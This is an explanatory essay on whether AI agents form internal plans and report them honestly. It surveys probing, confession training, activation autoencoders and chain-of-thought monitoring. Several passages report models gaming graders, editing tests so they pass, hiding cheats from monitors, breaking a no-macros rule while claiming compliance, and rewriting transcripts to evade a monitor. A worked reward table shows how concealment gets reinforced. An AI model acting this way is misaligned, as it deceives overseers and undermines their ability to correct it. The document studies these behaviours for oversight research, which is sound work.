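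Even when the network represents a line of moves, that line may not determine the move it plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated these tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed there or had worked normally and been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences among moves, override look-ahead. In such a position, an overseer who read out the internal line would get a well-formed plan for a move the network doesn't make. A coding agent that writes one thing and does another fails in the same way, but here the mismatch occurs inside a single forward pass.

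Leela's network therefore contains more than its training targets did. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained is similar in design and strength, and Jenner and colleagues suggest it may look ahead too. If it does, its aimless play in won positions shows that looking ahead on each turn doesn't guarantee a plan that lasts across turns.

### Plans that last for fifty moves

DRC, the Sokoban agent that behaved as if it planned, does keep information from one move to the next. It is a recurrent network, so its activations feed back into it, and it performs three rounds of computation before each move. Its developers trained it by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a planner to imitate or a world model to search.

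Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read DRC's plans one square at a time. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square and which way. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and used only the activations for its own square. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The arrows predicted the agent's later actions better when it had to stand still for five steps before starting.

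To test whether the agent used these routes, they built levels with a short way and a long way to the goal. The agent normally took the short one. They then edited its activations g at chosen squares by adding the direction w that the probe had learned for a particular prediction:

g′ = g + w

The researchers added the direction for "never" on the short route and the direction for entering the long route at its start. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random directions of similar size had these effects in 28% to 34% and 4% to 32% of levels, respectively. The arrows were therefore part of the plan the agent acted on, not merely a by-product of it.

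Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a version of this test on a similar agent, using difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. Their probe for box movements could predict more than 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Editing the activations to change a predicted push changed the actual push 49% of the time. Edits that would have trapped a box against a wall often failed. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

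The probe for the agent's own footsteps predicted fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 compared with 86 for the box probe, but editing what it read changed the agent's action only 7% of the time. Although both probes produce a plausible list of future steps, only the box probe reads something that strongly drives behavior, and nobody could have learned this from the predictions alone.

It is less clear whether such a plan shows why the agent chose its route. Bush and colleagues saw the agent form an obvious route, abandon it when it proved unworkable, and form another, which looks like evaluating alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw revisions, but they couldn't find several plans held at once or a score for comparing them, and concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't search in that sense. If they are right, researchers could read out the agent's full route but would find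 no list of rejected routes with it.

Early in a level, the agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that it was mostly gaining time to compute. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and when they gave it six free steps to think at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. A true explanation of the circling would be that the route wasn't ready. That reason concerns the agent's own computation, and a readout of where the boxes will go doesn't contain it.

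Later work made the plan easier to read. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that particular channels of the network's memory store the future pushes. High activation at a square in one of these channels means the agent will push a box there in that channel's direction. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and puts negative values at obstacles. Someone with this description can read the route almost directly. But Sokoban is an unusually favorable case because the network lays out the plan on the same grid as the board, and nobody knows in advance what layout a plan to repair software would have.

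### Rhymes and short answers

In language models, researchers have looked for plans in tasks where a later word constrains earlier ones. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that stand for recognizable things, and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The model's choice of rhyme influenced the words leading up to it, so it counts as a plan in the sense used here, though a very short one.

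*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests these claims on models with published weights, restates the original figures. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. Either their tools missed the features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan its rhymes.

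In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method to test 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines with one rhyme sound, did the same for another sound, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the activations at a single token steered the model from one rhyme to the other. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered toward "-ight".

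The words before the rhyme had changed as well. To check that they led toward the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the final word again. It chose words with the intended sound more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words did lead toward the new rhyme. Similarly, when they steered a model's answer to a question from a word such as "eye" toward one such as "heart", the model became more likely to write "a" than "an" before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found a similar mechanism in Qwen-3 models, where a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an". This ability grew with model size. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

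Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model that Maar and colleagues tried. The models may have planned the end of the second line, or they may have no such plan and look back at the first line each time they write a word, in which case steering changed what they read there. Steering at the line break is a better test, because nothing there needs to rhyme. It had a pronounced effect in only two sizes of Google's Gemma models.

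Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest model from each of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of runs. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at the line break but worked well at the last word of the first line. Those two models had a readable sign of the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it. A plan report based on that sign would be right about the rhyme but wrong about its cause. If the model later changed course, the sign might not change with it.

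### How far ahead language models look

Planning a rhyme means looking about eight tokens ahead, while a software repair can run to thousands of tokens. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of two reasoning models to predict the next several tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. The activations came from throughout the models' chains of thought on 12 kinds of task.

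One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The models went through the list and kept a count. After the second-to-last digit, the probe predicted the final answer with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. After the last digit, its accuracy jumped to 97% for one model and 94% for the other. On questions of common sense or general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer much earlier, but these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early predictions reflect a coarse "gist" and not a worked-out plan.

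This agrees with the argument from necessity, but a model can have a plan without being able to predict its answer. A person who sets out to count a list has a good plan, to go through it one digit at a time, and doesn't know what the count will be. The tests of upcoming tokens and of length are more relevant to planning, and they also found little foresight. One model's next two tokens were fairly predictable, but accuracy declined for later tokens, except in tasks with a regular pattern such as counting. The probes could predict the length of the reasoning on the counting task, but that can be inferred from the length of the list.

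A failed probe can't prove that a plan is absent, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't read. How far ahead a model represents its output also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's early activations share with its later decisions. The shared information fell off quickly when the model had to produce strings that follow a grammar, but stayed high when it had to find a path. The path-finding models also kept information about correct routes they hadn't taken. On short problems, they kept six to eight times as much information about these routes as about unrelated decoys, but on long problems less than twice as much. A report of reasons would need this trace of rejected alternatives, but it was faint on long problems.

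Early plans may also change as the model writes. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two small models produce lists of 60 guesses at people's heights. They measured how well the activations at one point predicted the number eight tokens later. The prediction was weaker early in the list, but near the end it explained close to 80% of the variation for one model and almost all of it for the other. They suggest that the model starts from an unfamiliar human prompt and settles on a plan as its own text accumulates. Repetition may also explain part of the result, because the models always chose their most likely token, which often leads to repetitive text that is easy to predict. On either account, activations at the start of a task, when an overseer would most like a report, are a poor guide to its later steps.

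### What a true report would contain

An agent without a written plan could be in any of several conditions, and the true answer to a question about its intentions is different in each.

The network may represent no future steps. The chess player that switches between winning lines seems close to this. It can truthfully report its next move and the score that made it choose that move, and should add that it hasn't decided on any later moves. A supervisor can run the policy forward and add a forecast. But "I intend to force mate in five" would be a false report, even if mate in five followed, because no such intention influenced the move.

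An amortized policy may instead hold a brief internal plan, as Leela's network did when it gave up the knight. A true report then names only the steps that the network represents. It can also give a real reason for a move. The patching results support saying that the knight goes to g6 because the rook can then go to h4. Such a report goes out of date quickly. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad route on their Sokoban agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

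A policy can also have a stable disposition without a plan. Suppose training rewarded the second build of the invoice agent for passing tests, and it acquired the habit of changing the expected value whenever a test fails by a cent. Before it opens the test file, its activations may contain nothing about the edit, but it makes the edit in nearly every run. If asked whether it is planning to change the test, it could honestly answer no. To be informative as well as truthful, it would have to report that it usually changes the expected value when a test fails by a cent. It does this because of how it was trained, not because of a goal it is now pursuing. Devstral-small may be a harmless example, since it mostly followed its usual repair routine even after researchers removed the plan.

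Dispositions are the hardest of these conditions to detect for an overseer who asks only about plans, because an agent can truthfully deny planning anything and still have a habit that does as much damage as a harmful plan. It is better to describe a situation, ask the agent what it would do, and then create that situation to check the answer.

Rollouts and interventions together can help tell the conditions apart. If repeated runs from slightly different starting points diverge after the next action, the agent has probably settled nothing beyond that action. If the runs keep arriving at the same later step, researchers can look for a representation of that step and edit it. If the edit changes the agent's current action, the agent has a plan. If they find no such representation, a disposition is more likely, although they may have looked in the wrong place.

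An agent can be in more than one condition at once. The Sokoban agent has a route for its boxes dozens of moves ahead, and also a habit of pacing that doesn't appear in the route. The studies of language models suggest that the second build has a short plan for part of the command it is writing, and that dispositions account for most of what comes after. If so, a supervisor who asks about its next step can at best get a definite answer about one command and a description of what it usually does for the rest of the repair.

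## Reports from a model that has no written plan to copy

The second build has no file to quote, so any report of its intentions has to come from the network. A supervisor can ask the model and rely on what it has learned about itself. Developers can train it to answer such questions truthfully. Researchers can also use a second model to translate the first model's activations into sentences, instead of relying on its answers. All these methods can produce fluent guesses, so the supervisor needs a way to tell a guess from a report.

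### Asking a model about itself

A model that reports preferring large apartments may only be repeating what most people prefer. To rule this out, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained them further on new examples) to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options in each choice differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character took the option with the higher score:

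score(o) = Σ ωᵢ · oᵢ, summed over the five attributes

Here ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i, and oᵢ is the option's value for that attribute on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −50 for floor area, and two condos are equal in everything else. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 72 − 30 = 42. One with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 5 = 35, so Macbeth takes the first. The models received 50 such choices per character but never the weights.

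Plunkett and colleagues then used new choices to estimate the weights the models were using. They asked the models to state those weights in separate sessions, so the models could not work them out by looking back at their own choices. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so guessing from common sense explains very little of the result.

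Training the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters improved their reports for the other 50. The correlations between reported and real weights were then 0.74 and 0.75, compared with a best figure of about 0.80 for people in similar tests. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variation in the real weights unexplained.

The practice also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models based their choices on their own ideas of what such a character would like, which common sense predicts well.

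The method comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who used examples of behavior to make models risk-seeking or risk-averse. The models could then describe this tendency, although nothing in their context window mentioned it. A model that had learned to write insecure code would also describe its code as insecure. If the second build habitually changed expected values in tests, this sort of question might reveal it.

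It is unclear how the models do this. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. The fine-tuning that taught a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it a description of Macbeth's tastes, which it repeats when asked. Such a report would be accurate, but the weights the model uses to choose would not have caused it. If later training changed the model's choices, the stored description might stay the same.

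A stored description can cover a disposition, because the disposition already existed during training, but it can't cover a plan the agent has just formed for a program it had never seen. Preference weights also predict a choice only when the options are known. Anyone who knows Macbeth's weights and the details of two condos can calculate which one he will choose, but an agent's options at step five depend on what it finds in the first four steps. An agent that truthfully reports a strong preference for passing tests with few edits gives its supervisor a reason to watch the test file, but doesn't reveal whether it is about to edit that file.

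Binder and colleagues (2024) came closer to a plan report. They trained models to predict features of their own responses without producing the responses, and each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. The same comparison would also be a good way to check an agent's answers. If another model reads the transcript and predicts the next command just as well, the agent's prediction is not evidence of special self-knowledge.

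A model could pass Binder and colleagues' test by working out its response internally and then reading off the feature it is asked about. This amounts to a one-step rollout, so an overseer has no reason to object. To report its second command, however, the model would also have to predict what the first will return.

### Training a model to confess

Even a model that can describe its behavior accurately may have an incentive not to. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reduce that incentive, tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty,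 and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives more for the admission.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" even though the counts were wrong, apparently to fool the grader. In its confession, it reported that it had not complied.

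OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the proportion of violations it concealed or overlooked depends on how often it misbehaved. That proportion would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half the cases and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

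The judge that scores confessions usually has no independent record of what the model did wrong. OpenAI relies on the assumption that a true account with evidence is easier to write than a coherent false one. To test this, it used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure. This is encouraging for confessions about broken instructions, where the answer itself contains the evidence. Confessions about motives are a harder case, because a false motive takes one sentence to state and there may be nothing to check it against.

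Copying admissions from the chain of thought can't fully explain the model's confessions, because confessions still worked when the model had answered without a chain of thought. When there is one, confessing would be easy if the model could reread it and copy from it. In the letter example, the model had already written in its chain of thought that the word counts "may not be exact". OpenAI's announcement leaves open whether the model can see this text when it confesses.

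Even in those cases, the model could read the instructions and its own answer. Anyone can count the words in a sentence and see that the label is wrong, so a correct confession may require no knowledge of what went on inside the network. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, also doubted that the training had made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training, and its failures didn't look deliberate, so the model may mainly have learned to be more thorough.

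Confessions describe past actions, but developers could get plan reports in a similar way by requesting a report before the agent acts and scoring it against what the agent then does. They would still need a judge to assess the reported reasons, but not the steps. However, the reward for the report would be harder to keep separate from the reward for the task. A confession can't change an answer the model has already given, whereas a plan report stays in the context window while the agent works, and the agent could raise its report score by choosing actions that are easy to predict. If overseers also block some of the steps it reports, honest reports will reduce its task reward.

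### Training a model to disclose an objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tested whether a model that learns to admit small mistakes will also admit to a secret objective. They wrote 385 high-school questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned to give false answers and to admit them.

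They then gave it much longer tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns, with a secret objective in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and an order not to reveal it. In one task, the agent had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. In another, it had to organize a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address.

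Before the training, the model denied having a hidden objective every time. Afterward, direct questions detected the hidden objective with an F1 score of 0.98:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's admissions that were true, and R is the share of hidden objectives that it admitted. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details. In response to follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of these details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. The training didn't stop the model from pursuing the objectives or make it any worse at evading a monitor.

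These are strong results for disclosure, but the agent could copy the objective from its system prompt. Its success rate at carrying out the hidden objective ranged from 45% to 100%, and an admission counted as correct whether or not the agent had succeeded. The score therefore measures whether the model reveals an instruction it received, which may differ from the plan it is following.

Li and colleagues also had the original GPT-4.1 perform the tasks, then questioned the trained model with the original's transcripts as context. The trained model detected hidden objectives slightly less well and recovered fewer details than when it had performed the tasks itself, but it still did far better than the original. It could report objectives it had never acted on because it could read them in the transcripts.

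Practice in admitting mistakes may not make a model honest in general. Marks objected that GPT-4.1 already admitted its mistakes on questions like these before any training, so the practice had no dishonesty to correct. Li and colleagues' own comparisons support this objection. When they trained the model on the admissions alone, without the false answers, detection fell sharply on two tasks and the model revealed no details on any of them. Training on the false answers alone reduced the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%, where guessing gives 50%. So the full procedure may have worked by making the model less truthful and then correcting it.

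On this reading, developers who want honest plan reports must train on cases where the model would otherwise misreport its plan, and they must know the true plan to write the correct answer. A comparison by Li and colleagues makes this requirement stricter. They used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, and trained it either to say that its answers were wrong or to say that they were right, as it mistakenly believed. Only the training that matched the model's beliefs carried over well to hidden objectives. Plunkett and colleagues knew the right reports for Macbeth's condos because they had chosen the weights, but nobody has such an answer key for a plan that an agent forms on its own.

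Some of the admissions may also have been disobedience. The system prompt told the model to keep the objective secret, and after the training the model followed the system prompt in 61% of its conflicts with the user, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. They also caution that a model might acquire an objective in training and pursue it without being able to describe it. This could be true of the second build.

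### Translating activations into sentences

Each probe in the previous section could detect only what researchers had trained it to detect, such as where a box would go next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that other tools for studying activations produce complex outputs that still need interpretation. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

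An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation and a question about it. It is trained on examples from texts where the answer is known. For instance, the activation may come from a conversation in which the user has asked the assistant to bring up quantum mechanics. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that simply rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. This is a danger for plan reports because a question such as "Is the agent planning to edit the test?" suggests the plan, and the oracle can then fill in the details.

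A natural language autoencoder works without a question. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. The score is the share of the variation in the activations that survives the trip through text:

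FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

AR(z) is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E averages over many examples. The score is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started them off with plain English summaries and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

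They also repeated the test with the carrot and the rabbit, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the end of the first line mentioned a coming rhyme on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then tended to end its line with "mouse" or "house", though the edit succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled. This is still the right kind of test for a plan report, because it shows that the rhyme named in the description had some influence on what the model wrote.

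The same descriptions mentioned a verse "that's short and sweet" that was not in the prompt. Such false details were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. By these standards, a supervisor could put more trust in repeated signs that the agent is about to change a test than in one description of the exact line it will change. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for claims about the input, and claims about a model's intentions may be more or less reliable.

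Timing can help distinguish a plan from an afterthought. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, also indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

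Descriptions can also include reasons that a model leaves out of its text. Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and added a variable to its script stating that it had used none. The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model never mentioned in its written output.

Descriptions of plans call for particular caution because of how the verbalizer was trained. Its training started with summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" as it predicted the next words. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) traces the descriptions' inner-monologue tone partly to this. Because of these summaries, the verbalizer also learned from the start to write about what should come next. When it describes an upcoming step, it may be giving a sensible prediction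 based on the activation, even if the model has not planned that step. Reading more descriptions can't distinguish such a prediction from a plan, but editing the description and watching the agent's behavior can help.

In a larger test, an automated investigator had to find the root cause of misbehavior in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. According to Dubach, investigators with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the model's training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, four to five times the rate of investigators without an autoencoder. The autoencoder's descriptions are evidently a good source of leads, but most of these investigations still failed.

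The verbalizer also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, applies a single linear calculation at each layer and lists words for the concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. A linear calculation is less able to make up an explanation than a language model is, but a supervisor can't tell from a list such as "test, total, edit" whether the agent means to edit the total or avoid editing it.

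Despite the cost, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that monitors that inspect activations directly are becoming more urgent because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey lists improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors as work still to be done.

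### What these reports cost beside a written plan

None of these methods is as cheap as copying a file, but the differences vary across the four costs:

| Source of the report | Producing it | Checking it | Lost performance | Motive to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Almost nothing once the plan exists | Does the agent follow the text? | Extra tokens, though writing may help with the task | The agent can write one plan and follow another |
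| Asking | One question | Would an outsider have guessed the same? | Little, but the answer may influence later actions | The same as for any other answer |
| Training to report | Examples or a judge | As with asking, plus whether the training carries over to plans | Small in tests so far | Lower if honesty can't reduce other rewards |
| Translating activations | Two further models and heavy computation | Does editing the description change the behavior? | None for the agent itself | Lower, since the agent does not write the report |

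The written plan's clearest remaining advantage is that it is easier to check. Its text existed before the supervisor asked, so the supervisor only has to find out whether the agent will follow it. With the other methods, the supervisor also has to find out whether the report describes anything that was in the network beforehand.

The written plan lacks this advantage in the last column because the model that writes it would gain from hiding a step. Training rewards a verbalizer for reconstructing activations, so it gains nothing from the agent's success. This protection is incomplete, because the verbalizer can only describe what the activation contains in a form it can read. Developers could also weaken the protection by penalizing the agent for descriptions that look bad, since the agent might then learn activations that yield harmless descriptions.

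Because the methods fail in different ways, a disagreement between them is informative. Suppose the second build answers that it will move the rounding, but descriptions of its last several activations repeatedly mention the expected total in the test. The supervisor can't tell from this which is right, but can pause the agent and check with a rollout.

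## How training can separate the written plan from the operative one

An agent gains from leaving a step out of its written plan only if something rewards the omission. A supervisor could create that reward by blocking the steps an agent reports. Training can create it on a much larger scale, because reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high reward more common over a very large number of attempts. Any training signal that rewards or penalizes text puts optimization pressure on it, even if the signal reaches that text only through parameters shared with other text.

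### The price of an admission

Suppose the company trains the first build of its invoice agent by reinforcement learning. A run earns 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Honest repairs succeed in 60% of attempts, so they earn 0.6 on average. Changing the expected total in the test always works, so it earns 1.0. To discourage this, the company has another model read the agent's chain of thought and subtracts a penalty if the text admits to the cheat:

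reward = outcome − λ × admission

The admission term is 1 if the text states the cheat and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the penalty. These are the average rewards:

| What the agent does | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, and silence halves the cheat's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheat, stated in the text | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheat, not stated | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

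With λ = 0.5, an openly stated cheat earns 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is less than honest work. The penalty works as the company intended as long as the agent always states its cheats. But an unstated cheat still earns 1.0, more than either. If the agent even occasionally leaves out the admission by chance, training will make those runs more common. A penalty of 0.2 is too small to make open cheating earn less than honest work, but it still makes unstated cheating earn more than open cheating.

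With λ = 0, cheating earns 1.0 whether or not the agent writes about it, so training doesn't favor hiding the cheat. The agent will still learn to cheat, since cheating earns more than honest work, but the company can read about it in the chain of thought and make the test files read-only.

The last column shows what happens if the agent needs written reasoning to cheat well. If leaving the cheat out of the text halves its success rate, it earns 0.5, and honest work again earns more. In this example, honest work comes out ahead only if the omission lowers the cheat's reward by more than 0.4. This is the argument from necessity in numerical form, and it offers little protection against a cheat as simple as changing one number.

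### Training against a monitor

OpenAI tried such a penalty in an experiment reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first had GPT-4o monitor a more capable reasoning model during its training. Two forms of cheating had spread to nearly all of the coding tasks. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60% of the cases, while one that also read the chain of thought caught 95%. This high detection rate raised the question of whether training on the monitor's verdicts would stop the cheating.

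The researchers used a less advanced agent for that experiment, on tasks much like the invoice repair. The agent received a small codebase in which some tests failed, and it earned a reward if all the tests passed at the end. It was able to edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers counted a run as cheating if all the tests passed at the end but at least one failed after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This let them detect such cheating without reading the agent's reasoning.

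Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on, and the cheating was plain in its chain of thought. By halfway through training, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught almost every case.

They then changed the reward so that a run had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. Throughout training, this agent produced more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated fairly often, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. The agent's reasoning now looked like an ordinary attempt at a repair even when it was cheating, so a plan report copied from that reasoning would have been false in those cases.

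Early in training, the penalty clearly helped. The agent solved more tasks than the first agent and cheated no more, and concealment appeared only later. This fits the formula if unstated cheats were rare at first, since training can't reinforce behavior that the agent hardly ever produces. Baker and colleagues could see when concealment began only because they had an independent test for cheating. Few real tasks have such a test, so a developer who hoped to stop training before concealment began would usually have trouble knowing when to stop.

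The monitor can also filter solutions after training. Baker and colleagues had each agent keep producing solutions until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. The share of tasks in which the accepted solution was a cheat stayed low for the agent trained without the penalty, but began to rise quickly about a quarter of the way through training for the agent trained with it. Filtering took a lot of compute, though, because midway through training the monitor often rejected all 32 solutions from the first agent, which was more open about cheating.

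These cheats were simple, and the monitor could not see the agent's actions. An overseer who also looked at the edited test file would have caught many of them. Baker and colleagues expect complex cheating to be harder to conceal, but they expect concealment to get easier as models improve.

Feedback from a monitor makes reward hacking much easier to disguise. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacking so that the company's training monitor would be less likely to flag them. When the model had one try, the monitor rated all the rewritten hacks as severe. When it had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard for the monitor because the company doesn't train its models against it.

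### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

Removing the reward penalty on the chain of thought doesn't remove all pressure on its text. Suppose the company now grades only the agent's final message to the developer, and subtracts 0.5 if the message mentions tampering with a test.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, from late 2025, identifies two ways in which supervising only the output can still change the reasoning. One is generalization. The same parameters produce the message and the reasoning, so a model that learns to write safe-looking messages may start to write safe-looking reasoning too.

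Training can also discourage a model from discussing a cheat in its reasoning, because the model writes its reasoning before its message and the reasoning affects what the message says. Suppose a successful cheat earns a reward of 1, minus an average of 0.5 if the agent's message mentions it. Suppose also that the message mentions the cheat 70% of the time when the reasoning discusses it and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The average reward is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 when the reasoning discusses the cheat and 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 when it doesn't. Reinforcement learning credits the whole run, including the chain of thought, so reasoning that leaves out the cheat becomes more common even though no grader has read it.

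An earlier note from the same project, *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, reports this kind of spillover in toy environments. Penalizing a property only in the output also suppressed it in the chain of thought, even when it was relevant to completing the task. The later work also tested two countermeasures. According to the team's summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, these made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, while matching or improving on the task performance of ordinary training.

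Length penalties, which developers use because tokens cost money, are another source of pressure. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. After 200 training steps, its reasoning on difficult science questions had shortened from an average of 71 sentences to 24. A language model rated how completely the text covered the reasoning behind the answer and how easily a person could follow it. The combined score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

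Cutting two-thirds of the sentences lowered the score by less than a tenth, which suggests that many of them added little for the reader. But the judge checked for the reasoning needed to reach an answer, and an agent can cheat without writing the sentence that admits it. A length penalty therefore favors dropping that sentence first.

Baker and colleagues list several weaker pressures. If users choose between two answers after seeing summaries of the reasoning, their choices reward reasoning that summarizes well. Repairing faulty training tasks can also have an effect if developers repair only those in which the monitor caught cheating, because training then continues to reward runs in which agents cheated without saying so.

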